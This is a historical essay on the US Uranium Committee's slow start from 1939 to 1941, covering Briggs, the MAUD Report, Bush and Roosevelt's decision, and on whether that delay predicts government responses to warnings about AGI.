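# The Uranium Committee's delay, 1939 to 1941, as an analogy for slow government response to AI warnings

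## Einstein's letter and the slow start of the Uranium Committee

The Advisory Committee on Uranium, or Uranium Committee, was the first body the United States government set up to study nuclear fission. President Franklin Roosevelt appointed it in October 1939, after Albert Einstein warned him that uranium might make a new kind of bomb possible. The government then took about two years to commit to a serious effort to build one. Some writers on AI see that delay as a preview of how governments will treat warnings about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work.

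### Fission, chain reactions and critical mass

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium nuclei broke into two roughly equal pieces when neutrons struck them. Lise Meitner, a refugee physicist in Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the split, which Frisch named fission, released a large amount of energy. Complete fission of one kilogram of the right kind of uranium would release as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT.

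Fission also releases neutrons, usually two, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. The reaction's progress depends on k, the ratio of the neutrons in one generation to those in the generation before, so one neutron becomes kⁿ neutrons after n generations. The reaction dies out at k = 0.99, but at k = 2, eighty generations are enough to split about half a kilogram of uranium.

*Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the official American history of 1945 hosted online by the Nuclear Weapon Archive, lists three things that lower k: some neutrons escape through the surface, uranium nuclei absorb some without splitting, and impurities absorb others. Escape depends on surface area, which grows as the square of the radius, while fission happens throughout the volume, which grows as the cube. A small lump therefore loses too many neutrons to sustain the reaction. The critical mass is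 the smallest amount that can sustain it.

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, and only 0.7% is the lighter form, uranium-235. In March 1940 John Dunning's group at Columbia University, working with Alfred Nier of Minnesota, showed that slow neutrons split only uranium-235. The two forms are chemically identical and differ in mass by about one per cent, so separating them is very laborious.

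The other distinction is between fast and slow neutrons. Fission releases fast neutrons, but collisions with a moderator, a light material such as graphite, slow them down, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. A large pile of natural uranium and graphite might therefore produce power. It would make a poor bomb, because a slow-neutron reaction blows the uranium apart before much of it has split. An effective bomb needs fast neutrons acting in separated uranium-235 or in plutonium, an artificial element that Berkeley chemists first identified in early 1941.

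### From the letter to the reviews of 1941

Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist newly arrived at Columbia, made the first approach to Washington in March 1939. He briefed the Navy, which expressed interest and asked for further news, but nothing came of it. That July Leo Szilard, a refugee who had conceived of the neutron chain reaction in 1933, went to Long Island with fellow Hungarian Eugene Wigner to see Einstein. They feared that Germany would get hold of the Belgian Congo's uranium. Szilard drafted the letter that Einstein signed, dated 2 August 1939. In the text that the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reproduces, Einstein wrote that a chain reaction was almost certainly within reach, and that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable, "though much less certain".

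Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist and friend of Roosevelt's, agreed to deliver Einstein's letter but did not meet the president until 11 October. *The Manhattan Project*, a Department of Energy history (Gosling, 2010), says Roosevelt took two months to see Sachs after receiving the letter. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History places the delay before Roosevelt received it, saying that Sachs wanted to present the material in person but could not get an appointment because war had broken out. Roosevelt worried at first about the money, but was persuaded over breakfast the next morning. "What you are after is to see the Nazis don't blow us up," he told Sachs, according to the museum's page *The S-1 Committee* (2017).

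Roosevelt appointed a committee of Lyman Briggs, a physicist who directed the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, Colonel Keith Adamson of the Army and Commander Gilbert Hoover of the Navy. Szilard, Wigner, Sachs and the physicist Edward Teller joined them for the first meeting on 21 October. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official history of 1945, gives the fullest record of what followed. Smyth, who wrote it, joined the enlarged committee in the summer of 1941. The committee's report of 1 November 1939 mentioned both atomic power and an atomic bomb, and asked for four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide to measure how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Roosevelt had the report put on file. In a memorandum of 20 February 1940, Briggs reported the first funding, $6,000 transferred by the Army and Navy.

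A second meeting in late April 1940 ended without recommendations because the carbon measurements at Columbia were not finished. The results arrived in May and were encouraging. On 15 June a group of physicists Briggs had convened proposed spending about $40,000 on more measurements and $100,000 on an intermediate experiment with a pile a fifth to a quarter of the estimated critical size.

That month Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), a civilian agency for weapons research under the engineer Vannevar Bush, and placed the Uranium Committee inside it. Briggs stayed as chairman and the officers left. Bush barred foreign-born scientists from membership for security reasons.

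By the spring of 1941 Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, had lost patience. His colleagues had just discovered plutonium, which offered a second route to a bomb because a working reactor would make it from plentiful uranium-238. Lawrence took his case to the physicist Karl Compton, who warned Bush that Germany was surely making progress and that Briggs's committee was moving too slowly. Bush made Lawrence an adviser to Briggs and asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review. Karl's brother Arthur Compton, of the University of Chicago, chaired it.

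The National Academy of Sciences reviewers reported on 17 May. They saw three military uses: radioactive material to scatter over enemy territory, not before 1943; power for ships, at least three years after the first chain reaction; and bombs, unlikely before 1945. They recommended six months of intensified work and then another review. Bush asked for a second opinion from a panel that included engineers. On 11 July that panel endorsed the first report but did not promise any immediate applications. Within days, Bush received from London a draft of the MAUD Report, the British study which concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible within about two years.

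### Why the work went slowly

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Ord (2022) blames "a badly run, resource-poor committee" and puts the delay at three years. That figure is too high, because the committee's first meeting was only 26 months before the reorganisation of December 1941. The claim that the committee lacked resources is easier to support.

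For its first eight months the committee had three members, all with other jobs, and no budget of its own. Its first two meetings were six months apart. In *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, a paper he gave Briggs in October 1939, Szilard (1939) priced graphite at 15 cents a pound and uranium oxide at $2.50. At those rates the four tons of graphite cost a little over $1,000 and the fifty tons of oxide at least $250,000, so the $6,000 could pay for the graphite but only a small fraction of the oxide.

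The move into the NDRC did not solve this problem. Gosling says that it gave the work more direct access to money, but Smyth records that the first funds still came from the Army and Navy. In June 1940 the physicists estimated that they needed about $140,000, but Columbia received a contract for only $40,000, and not until November. A year later the NDRC had approved sixteen uranium projects totaling about $300,000, while its radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars.

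Briggs was 65 when Roosevelt chose him. The museum's biographical page, *Lyman Briggs*, says that he was in ill health and had trouble finding the money that physicists asked for. It is hard to tell how much his health mattered. No particular lapse traces back to it, and his grandson, who lived with him in 1942, remembered canoeing down the Potomac with him to open-air concerts.

His workload is better documented. NIST's *World War II Research (1941-45)*, the Bureau's own history, records that he offered its services for war on the day Germany invaded Poland, and that by July 1940 he was asking permission to close the laboratories to ordinary visitors because so much of their work had become confidential. Uranium was one of many jobs for the Bureau's staff, who were also working on optical glass, substitute metals and aircraft parts.

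The officers were sceptical. Richard Rhodes, whose *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) is the standard account, retells the physicists' memories of the October meeting, at which Adamson objected that a new weapon usually needs two wars to prove itself and that morale wins wars anyway. That summer, the Navy had told Szilard that it could hardly support such research. Still, the Army and Navy provided the first $6,000. Military doubt can explain the slow first winter but little of the later delay, since the pace barely changed after June 1940, when the officers had gone.

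Bush had a different difficulty because most of the people urging more uranium research would be the ones to do it. Lawrence's complaint came with a proposal to convert one of his own cyclotrons into a machine for separating uranium-235, and it soon brought money for plutonium work at Berkeley. He then sat on the Academy's panel, which urged particular emphasis on experiments with beryllium as a moderator. Those experiments were under way at Arthur Compton's own university, where, as Smyth notes, a colleague had begun them at Compton's suggestion. This was not improper, since few outsiders understood the subject. But Bush also needed physicists for radar and anti-submarine work, and he could not easily tell whether uranium research was urgent or its advocates were just enthusiastic about it.

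The emphasis on power began with the physicists. Einstein's letter called it much more likely than bombs, and Sachs opened his talk with Roosevelt on peaceful uses. Fermi, the leading experimenter, thought in 1939 that there was "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". A slow-neutron pile was the obvious first experiment, and its supporters also hoped it would persuade soldiers and sceptical colleagues that the idea was more than a dream. The official history cites this hope, along with secrecy, as a reason why bombs hardly appear in the records between the summer of 1940 and the autumn of 1941. The emphasis on power also worked against the project, because Bush and his colleagues at the NDRC came to fear that it would yield only power, which was a reason to spend the war's money elsewhere.

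The Academy panel's reviews made matters worse for Bush. He wanted to know whether uranium could affect a war that the United States might enter within months. The panel answered the looser question of whether the subject deserved more money, and it considered a struggle that might last "a decade or more". Both reports recommended more funding, and on 18 July 1941 the NDRC approved $267,000. Neither report concluded that a bomb would be ready in time, so neither gave Bush grounds for anything larger.

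### What was unknown

Some of the delay had physical causes that no chairman could have removed. The earliest estimates of critical mass were for natural uranium and were in tons. In *Memorandum of Leo Szilard*, which accompanied Einstein's letter, Szilard (1939) expected a bomb that would be too heavy for an aeroplane but that a boat might carry into a port. By the summer of 1940 physicists commonly guessed at between one and a hundred kilograms of uranium-235. Even with perfect separation, the low figure meant processing about 140 kilograms of natural uranium and the high one 14 tonnes, and nobody had separated enough uranium-235 to find out which was closer. According to Gosling, the only instrument that could separate it was the spectrometer, and a single one in 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to produce a gram. Without enriched samples, nobody could test whether fast neutrons would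 sustain a reaction in uranium-235.

The slow reaction was unproven too. American industry had produced no more than a few grams of uranium metal by 1940, and lack of materials held up the intermediate experiment. Columbia did not build its first lattice of graphite and uranium oxide, a cube eight feet on a side, until around July 1941. That autumn Fermi reported a value of k of about 0.87. Everyone agreed that purer materials would raise k, but no one could promise that it would exceed 1.

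Historians disagree about when the Americans grasped that a bomb needs fast neutrons. Ord, citing Rhodes, writes that the American programme failed to see why a slow-neutron bomb would fizzle and did not consider a fast-neutron one for two years, until the British pointed out both the problem and the solution. Gosling says that by early 1940 it was "already known that a bomb would require fission by fast neutrons".

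Papers from the period show that individual scientists knew fast neutrons might make a bomb possible. Fermi told the Navy in March 1939 that fast neutrons might give a reaction "of an explosive character". A *Memorandum* (1939) from April, among Szilard's papers, proposes a simple experiment to determine whether a fast chain reaction is possible. In his August paper for Roosevelt, Szilard wrote that if fast neutrons worked "it would be easy to construct extremely dangerous bombs". Roosevelt had received this warning before the committee first met.

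But it did not guide the committee's work. The Academy's report of May 1941 describes the chain reaction entirely in terms of slow neutrons, and states that an explosion would require a strong concentration of uranium-235 or of another element that slow neutrons can split. A fast-neutron bomb appears in the second report, in a memorandum by Lawrence, who suggested that enough plutonium would probably sustain a fast reaction and so make a "super bomb". This was before the MAUD draft reached Bush, although American scientists had been in touch with the British since the previous autumn.

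Ord's claim is therefore wrong about Fermi and Szilard and roughly right about the official reviews. In their early statements, Fermi and Szilard did not take the step that Frisch and Peierls (1940) took in Britain, in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*. Frisch, who had by then moved there, and Rudolf Peierls considered using a lump of nearly pure uranium-235, which they thought nobody had seriously considered before. They concluded that a moderate amount would make an extremely efficient explosive. Bush's ban on foreign-born members may have helped keep the American insight from developing. It shut out Fermi, Szilard, Wigner and Teller, though the committee went on consulting some of them.

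### The defence of Briggs

Briggs has been widely criticized, partly because of what a British visitor, Mark Oliphant, said about him in 1941. Peter Myers, who was Briggs's grandson, and Levelt Sengers take a kinder view in *Lyman James Briggs* (1999), a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences. They stress how little anyone knew in 1939, when physicists could not yet say which form of uranium slow neutrons split. They also credit Briggs with recommending an all-out effort to Roosevelt in 1941, but in Smyth's account Bush took the question to the president.

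Better evidence in Briggs's favor comes from people outside his family. According to Smyth, Briggs was the first to ask for an impartial outside review, in the spring of 1941. The Academy's panel noted that its call for a stronger effort agreed with what Briggs had urged on his committee's behalf, and it congratulated the committee on its "excellent progress". Some of this was courtesy, and the panel had close ties to the researchers Briggs funded, but it is still hard to reconcile with the view that he simply held the work back. The encyclopedia entry *Briggs, Lyman James* attributes his caution both to the limits of his legal mandate and to a general reluctance to rush into a project that seemed unlikely to succeed.

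Briggs also received cautious advice. Szilard, the most impatient of the physicists, told him in October 1939 that "no expenses need be incurred" on large-scale experiments until the carbon measurements were in, and that the government could hardly be advised to spend money on a stock of ore yet. But Szilard wanted preparations to begin at once, including promises of material from industry, so that a large experiment could start without delay. Briggs followed only the advice about spending. The favourable carbon result arrived in May 1940, but Columbia did not get its contract until November.

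## What ended the delay in 1941, and what it cost

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, made the case that changed minds in Washington. They worked on uranium because British security rules barred them, as enemy aliens, from radar research. Their memorandum of March 1940 led to the MAUD Committee, whose findings reached the Americans in July 1941.

### The British calculation

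Frisch and Peierls asked how much nearly pure uranium-235 a fast-neutron bomb would need. Their technical paper, which the bookseller Ptak (2008) reprints, starts from the fission cross-section, a measure of how large a target each nucleus presents to a neutron. Nobody had measured this for fast neutrons in uranium-235, so Frisch and Peierls argued from theory that almost every collision would cause fission, and assumed a value of 10⁻²³ cm². At that value, a neutron would travel an average of 2.6 centimetres through the metal before hitting a nucleus. They calculated that a sphere with a radius of 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres, would lose exactly as many surplus neutrons through its surface as fission supplied. The sphere would weigh about 600 grams.

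They also calculated how fast the reaction would grow. With slow neutrons, it takes at least a ten-thousandth of a second to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), so a slow-neutron bomb would release little more energy than ordinary explosives. With fast neutrons, the same growth takes about four billionths of a second. A sphere of twice the critical radius, weighing 4.7 kilograms, would release about a tenth of its fission energy before it flew apart.

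A second paper, written for officials, dealt with the bomb's consequences. Frisch and Peierls had no information that Germany was working on such a bomb, but all the relevant data had been published. They wrote that no shelter would withstand one, so the best defence was the threat to reply in kind. Separating the uranium would take months at least, so Britain could not wait until Germany had a bomb before starting. They added that the bomb would kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it.

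Mark Oliphant, the Australian physicist whose department they worked in, took the memorandum to Henry Tizard, who chaired the government's scientific committee on air defence. A year earlier Tizard had put the odds against a uranium bomb at 100,000 to one. He still passed the memorandum on, and the group that became the MAUD Committee met on 10 April 1940 under the physicist George Thomson.

This committee had even less money than its American counterpart. Four universities paid for the research themselves until September 1940, when the government gave them contracts worth £7,500, later raised to £12,000, and ordered £5,000 of uranium hexafluoride. That comes to about $68,000, compared with roughly $300,000 of uranium work the NDRC had approved by mid-1941. The comparison is rough, because British universities went on paying their professors. Still, money alone probably doesn't explain the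 Americans' slower progress. The British had a specific bomb to investigate, and they soon involved Frisch and Peierls, who had thought of it. They kept the two men off the main committee at first, but put them on a technical subcommittee in September 1940.

The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote in July that it had begun with "more skepticism than belief" but had come to think a bomb practicable. The bomb would contain 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms) of uranium-235, nearly twenty times the first estimate of the critical mass, but would still fit in a bomber. A gun would fire together two pieces of uranium, each too small to explode alone. The committee proposed to separate the uranium by gaseous diffusion, pumping a uranium gas through fine gauzes that the lighter form passes through slightly more easily. A plant producing a kilogram a day, enough for three bombs a month, would cost £5 million,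 and Imperial Chemical Industries thought the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

The committee also acknowledged that no small-scale test was possible. Even the smallest bomb needed a critical mass, and producing one required an expensive plant. Any government that wanted the weapon would have to commit itself before anyone could show that the weapon worked.

### The estimates and the outcome

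That autumn Arthur Compton's panel at the National Academy of Sciences (1941) made its own estimates, partly to check the British ones. The table compares both sets of estimates with Ord's figures for the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

| | MAUD Committee, July 1941 | National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 per bomb | about 11 kg | 2 to 100 kg | about 51 kg |
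| Cost of separation plant | $20 million | $50–100 million | at least $870 million |
| First bomb | material ready by end of 1943 | late 1944 to late 1945 | August 1945 |
| Explosive effect, in TNT | 1,800 tons | 30 tons per kg of uranium-235 | about 13,000 tons |

The American plants cost more than 40 times the British estimate, and Ord puts the operating cost per bomb at about 70 times what the British expected. The 40-fold comparison is fair because the planned British output and the actual American output were similar. The British had planned to produce a kilogram of uranium-235 a day. At the end of the war the United States was separating slightly less, roughly 300 kilograms a year, which was enough for one bomb every two months.

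The British predicted the size of the explosion more accurately. Ord takes their forecast to be 3.6 kilotons, about a quarter of the real yield. The report's own summary gives half that figure, but the two numbers may measure different things, since the summary gives destructive effect and Ord gives energy released. The real bomb held nearly five times as much uranium-235 as the British had planned for, so by either figure their forecast per kilogram was close.

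Compton's panel was right about the date and closer on cost, but its estimate was still far too low. It expected the plant and everything else to cost at most $130 million, and the whole American programme, including plutonium, cost about 14 times that. Neither estimate gave Roosevelt a realistic idea of what he was taking on, and an accurate one might well have made the decision harder.

The panel's range for the critical mass was hardly narrower than the guesses of 1940. The existing measurements allowed two values for the fast-neutron cross-section, one six times the other. A bare sphere needed about 27 kilograms of uranium-235 with the larger value and about 720 with the smaller. A shield that scattered neutrons back would halve the critical radius and so cut these masses to an eighth. After allowing for experimental error, the range was 2 to 100 kilograms. The panel did not think this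 uncertainty mattered much, because a larger bomb would also do more damage. Physicists still had not settled the cross-section when the government decided to go ahead, so the lack of a firm value cannot fully explain the delay.

### Oliphant and the reports in the safe

According to Gosling, the MAUD draft that Bush received in mid-July 1941 also went to James Conant, the president of Harvard. Conant had taken over the NDRC, and Bush had just become head of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Roosevelt had created on 28 June and which reported directly to him. Bush strengthened the Uranium Committee, putting Fermi in charge of theoretical studies despite having earlier banned foreign-born members. He also asked Compton's panel for a third review, this time telling it to address critical mass and destructive power.

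In late August Oliphant flew to the United States. The British had been sending the MAUD Committee's minutes and reports to Briggs and were puzzled to hear almost nothing back. In the recollection that Ptak quotes, Oliphant called on Briggs and found that "this inarticulate and unimpressive man had put the reports in his safe" without showing them to his committee. Oliphant took his complaint to Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley and spoke to Conant and Fermi.

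Ord credits Oliphant and Lawrence with winning the major commitment that followed. Bush had the draft of the British findings about six weeks before Oliphant arrived, so the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History is wrong to imply that the findings reached Bush because of Oliphant's visit. Gosling's account of what happened between the draft and Roosevelt's decision doesn't mention Oliphant.

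Conant's change of mind is better evidence that the lobbying mattered. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Moving Forward* (2014) quotes him telling the scientists pressing him in September 1941 that he had argued for putting the uranium project "in wraps for the duration of the war". He then said they had now shown him plans for a definite and highly effective weapon, and the United States had to make it first. Conant had received the same draft as Bush in July. If the quotation is accurate, the draft had not convinced him, and people he trusted had to.

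Nearly three months passed between the draft's arrival and Bush's meeting with Roosevelt, and Gosling does not date the steps in between. Oliphant may well have shortened that interval, but he certainly did not start the process. Even without Oliphant, Bush would probably have gone to Roosevelt, though perhaps later and with Conant doubtful.

By locking the British papers in his safe, Briggs probably hindered the researchers more than the decision. Bush had his own copy of the draft, but the committee's physicists did not have the papers. Americans had been in contact with the MAUD Committee since the autumn of 1940, so if Briggs was locking up its minutes from the start, his colleagues missed months of relevant British work.

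### Roosevelt's approval and Pearl Harbor

Bush saw Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace on 9 October 1941, without waiting for Compton. He summarized the British findings, discussed cost and time, and stressed how uncertain it all was. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible on research and development, but to come back for permission before starting production. Roosevelt also said he could find the money. Two days later he wrote to Winston Churchill, proposing that their countries coordinate their efforts.

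Compton's panel reported on 6 November, asking for "some millions of dollars" at once and suggesting that the programme might need reorganizing. Bush sent the report to Roosevelt on 27 November, and the next day the NDRC agreed to hand the uranium work over to the OSRD. On 6 December, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Conant told the Uranium Committee that there would be an "all out" effort, as Smyth records. Briggs remained chairman, but Lawrence, Compton and the chemist Harold Urey now ran the research, and a separate board took charge of engineering. Roosevelt returned the report on 19 January 1942 with a handwritten "OK" and advice that Bush keep it in his own safe.

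These dates help show whether ending the delay took a shock, meaning a harmful or alarming event that makes a danger plain to people who had discounted it. Bush was persuaded by a report. Pearl Harbor came two months after Roosevelt's decision and one day after Conant's announcement, so it cannot have caused either, and it gave nobody any new information about uranium.

However, in October Roosevelt approved only an effort by Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost. On 16 December, with the country at war, Wallace, Bush and the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, agreed to press ahead with pilot plants, at an estimated cost of four or five million dollars. By May 1942 Conant estimated that developing all five production methods would cost $500 million. Roosevelt approved a plan for full-scale expansion in June, and the Army created the Manhattan District to carry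 it out.

The war made these later steps much easier. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* describes a change by the spring of 1942 from "too little money and no deadlines" to plenty of money and too little time. In March 1942, Roosevelt wrote to Bush that time was "very much of the essence". Ord calculates that the whole programme cost as much as nine days of American war spending. In peacetime, Roosevelt would have had to justify an enormous secret factory that might produce nothing. He might have done so, but nothing he approved before Pearl Harbor committed him to building one.

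Germany's earlier invasions of France and the Soviet Union had also mattered, because the alarm they caused helped to create the agencies that Bush led. With France about to fall in June 1940, Bush won Roosevelt's approval for the NDRC in less than ten minutes. The OSRD followed six days after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Neither invasion added to what was known about uranium, and the work hardly sped up after the first. But by the time Bush had a convincing report, the agencies gave him direct access to the president.

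### How much time the United States lost

Roosevelt agreed to act on Einstein's letter on 12 October 1939 and gave Bush his instructions on 9 October 1941, almost exactly two years later. Ord's three years run to September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge of the Army's work. That is too long for the committee's own slow period, but it is a reasonable measure of how long the government spent relatively little. By Ord's figures, the United States spent $15 million up to September 1942 and about $1.8 billion in the next three years. Most of the $15 million was probably spent in 1942, since the NDRC had approved less than $1 million by the summer of 1941.

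The slow start may have delayed the bomb by less than two or three years. The nearest thing to an estimate from the time is the MAUD Committee's warning that any considerable delay from July 1941 would set the weapon back by the same amount. By that rule, the wait until Bush saw Roosevelt set it back by up to three months, and the wait until Groves's appointment by up to fourteen. But the rule holds only if there is a plan ready to carry out, and in 1939 there was none. Extra money then would have gone on measurements and on piles that could not yet sustain a reaction.

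Britain's pace gives a rough estimate of the time lost. The MAUD Committee took fifteen months from its first meeting to its report. At that pace the Uranium Committee, which first met in October 1939, would have reported in January 1941, about nine months before Bush went to Roosevelt. This may overstate the loss, because the British already had Frisch and Peierls's calculation when they started, and a president whose country was at peace might have done less with the same report.

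Nine months would still have mattered. A bomb in November 1944 would have come before Germany surrendered, though no one can know how it would have affected the war. Einstein and Szilard had feared that Germany would have a bomb and the United States would not. The delay did not lead to that, but the Americans had no way of knowing in 1941 that they had time to spare.

### Britain, the Soviet Union and Germany

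Britain was the first to conclude that a bomb was feasible, and it approved a project to build one, codenamed Tube Alloys, in August 1941. It could not spare the resources to build the plants while fighting for survival, so British scientists joined the American programme, and Britain did not test its own bomb until 1952. A faster judgement in Washington would have been more useful, because the United States had the industry to act on it.

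The Soviet government also learned of the MAUD Report in September 1941, when John Cairncross, a spy working as private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary. Ord notes that American scientists learned of the findings at about the same time or slightly later. But German troops were deep inside the Soviet Union, and uranium research had become a lower priority. By 1943 the revived programme had about 20 scientists.

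Germany started first. Officials held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April 1939, three months before Einstein signed his letter, and the war office began a project immediately afterwards. Yet Gosling judges that Germany was little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. Its government never settled on a coherent strategy, and the evidence suggests that its physicists did not consider a fast-neutron bomb. They also mismeasured graphite and rejected it as a moderator, which left them dependent on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Most of their experimental reactors had uranium in layers, which works less well than the lattice Szilard thought of in 1939. They first tried a lattice in February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops overran them.

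## How writers on AI use the committee's delay

The delay thesis is the claim that governments put off serious action on warnings about AGI until a shock forces them. Writers who take it from the uranium story seldom set out the whole argument, which runs like this:

1. Experts warn a government about a technology before anyone can prove that it is dangerous.
2. The government sets up a weak body, with little money and no power to commit the state to anything.
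3. That body can neither judge the warning nor act on it, and time passes.
4. A jolt from outside finally brings a serious commitment.
5. Warnings about AGI have so far produced only weak bodies of this kind, so serious action on AGI will also have to wait for a jolt.

The word "jolt" blurs the difference between evidence and a shock. A British report, which was evidence, moved Bush to act in 1941, but the delay thesis requires a shock. If a convincing report can end a delay, it makes sense for people worried about AGI to write one, but if only a shock can, the most they can do is have plans ready for afterwards.

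### Who makes the argument

Writers often make the general complaint that governments move too slowly for AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* argues that policymakers have no time for drawn-out consultation between agencies. A 2026 opinion piece in The Spectator Australia draws on Covid, arguing that in February 2020 governments watched the number of cases when they should have watched how fast it was doubling. But people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, disagree about what governments will do. In *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, Seth Herd reports meeting many who are certain that government will not intervene in time and others who are equally certain that it will.

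The Uranium Committee appears much less often. Some people who write about AI admire Rhodes's history of the bomb, and the LessWrong post *Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb* says it is as great as people say. Yet short retellings tend to leave the committee out. NYU Stern's *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* says the scientists' letter precipitated the Manhattan Project and does not mention, at that point, the two years between them.

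Scholars have not paid the committee much attention either. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and her review never mentions the committee, Briggs, the MAUD Report or Oliphant. At least two of the 43 works discuss the committee, Ord's study and researcher Katja Grace's study of Szilard, but Hatz takes other lessons from them. She takes from Ord the point that Soviet spies got through even the Manhattan Project's security, so a leading AI developer could not count on keeping its lead while it worked on safety at the last minute. Her lesson from Grace is that Szilard's campaign to keep fission research secret had mixed results.

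Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the fullest use of the committee in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicts that the American government will seem inattentive until AGI is close and then take charge of it within a year or two, as it did with the bomb. He calls the officials of 1939 incompetent and points out that Fermi waited months for $6,000, about $135,000 in today's money. He also says the British concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, and the American committee ignored their report for months. This overstates the neglect, because the British MAUD Committee did not report until July, and Bush had a draft that same month.

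Aschenbrenner says the Manhattan Project began once experimental results had convinced most of the scientists. He expects a similar consensus about AGI, not a shock alone, to move the government to act. Frightening demonstrations would help that consensus form, such as a system that helps novices make biological weapons or hacks critical infrastructure by itself. This is more a forecast than a complaint. He leaves open whether the government will take AGI seriously a couple of years before AI begins rapidly improving itself, which would leave time to secure the laboratories, or in the middle of that process.

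One weakness in the comparison is that the United States could lose two years on uranium and still build the first bomb, while a government that waited for a demonstration of AGI might not get a second chance. In a discussion of *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, one commenter suggests that the first effective warning might be transformative AI itself, when it would be too late to respond.

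Ord is as harsh about the committee but claims less. He does not predict that governments will be slow about AI, and he recommends treating the bomb's history as an account of "another traveller's journey in a nearby land". His comparison of five countries also weakens the idea that all governments delay. He judges that Germany reached a moderate level of political commitment in 1939, Britain in 1940, and Japan, which soon had about 100 researchers, in 1941. Those dates make the slow start look like an American failing. But none of these governments went on to spend nearly as much as the United States, and the British effort also began with a committee that had no money.

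### Whether the committee mattered

A more generous view is that the committee, though slow and too cautious, made the atomic bomb a respectable subject for scientists and officials, and that the Manhattan Project grew out of it. On this view, a government that is unsure about AGI should set up something similar, an independent group with the competence to work out what is likely to happen, since the specialists themselves disagree. Such a group would be worth having even if it moved slowly.

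The historical part of this is doubtful. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, commissioned Grace's study to find out whether Szilard's story holds lessons for AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarizes her findings that Einstein's letter led to the committee, but that the committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration. The historian Alex Wellerstein, one of her sources, says in Grace's 2014 *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that the real turning point "had nothing to do with the Advisory Committee at all", because the push came from Britain. If nobody had sent the letter, he thinks, some other part of the government, perhaps the Naval Research Laboratory, would have started a similar committee, and the bomb would have arrived at about the same time.

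Wellerstein admits that this is speculation, and he says the committee may have kept some scientists on uranium who would otherwise have gone to other war work. That is probably the most its defenders can claim. The committee paid for the measurements at Columbia and gave a few physicists a reason to stay with the subject, which was useful once Bush decided to go ahead.

If Wellerstein is right that the decision to build the bomb depended on a British calculation, the committee's critics have less reason to assume that a better chairman would have brought the bomb forward. A more energetic Briggs might have produced better measurements of graphite and much the same decision. To make a real difference, he would have had to get somebody to do the calculation that Frisch and Peierls did.

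### Bush's problem of judgment

Readers of Rhodes can come away with some sympathy for Bush. He was an engineer and inventor who was open to strange ideas, and in 1945 he published an essay describing a machine much like a personal computer. But the experts urging him on wanted the research money themselves, and adding engineers to the review panel didn't help much. Rhodes recounts that when Arthur Compton asked the engineers how long a bomb would take and what it would cost, they refused to guess, saying they lacked the data. Compton then suggested figures himself, and nobody objected.

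An official weighing warnings about AGI could easily end up in the same position. A small group of computer scientists might insist that AGI could be only a few years away, and that they have a research programme that would make it safe if the government paid for it. They can't say exactly when AGI will arrive or what the programme will cost. Other safety researchers, just as capable, might think that the danger is exaggerated or that the programme will fail. The official would have no good way to tell who is right, and paying for some small experiments before committing to anything large, much as Bush did, would seem reasonable.

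This is a good defence of starting with cheap experiments, but it doesn't excuse running them slowly. Columbia waited five months in 1940 for a fraction of the money the physicists had asked for. The experiments were also poorly suited to the question Bush most needed to answer, because a slow-neutron pile could not show whether a few kilograms of uranium-235 would explode. Frisch and Peierls made progress on that question with pencil-and-paper calculations. An official who pays for small experiments on AI would likewise need to check that the results could change the decision.

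### Where the bomb and AI differ

Hatz argues that most uses of the nuclear analogy do not require AI to resemble the bomb closely. A failed treaty can serve as a caution, and an ambitious proposal from the 1940s can make a new one seem less outlandish. But the delay thesis is a prediction, so it needs a closer resemblance. It holds only if whatever slowed the government in 1939 is also present now.

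One large difference is that Szilard asked the government to build something, while many people who warn about AGI want it to stop companies from building something, or at least to slow them down. Money can partly make up for a late start on a weapon, as it did in the Manhattan Project. A delay in restricting companies is harder to make up for, because they keep building in the meantime. Once somebody has published or stolen a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), no later law can undo that.

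It is also harder to get governments to agree to restraint. The sociologist Yashwant Singh, in *AI Has Its Einstein Moment. It’s Missing Everything That Came After* (2026), observes that slowing down immediately hurts whoever does it, while the risks of going faster are spread over everyone. No industry stood to lose much from a uranium project in 1939. The uranium story may therefore lead readers to expect governments to respond faster to calls for restraint than they will. It is a better analogy for proposals like Aschenbrenner's, in which the government would build or fund something itself.

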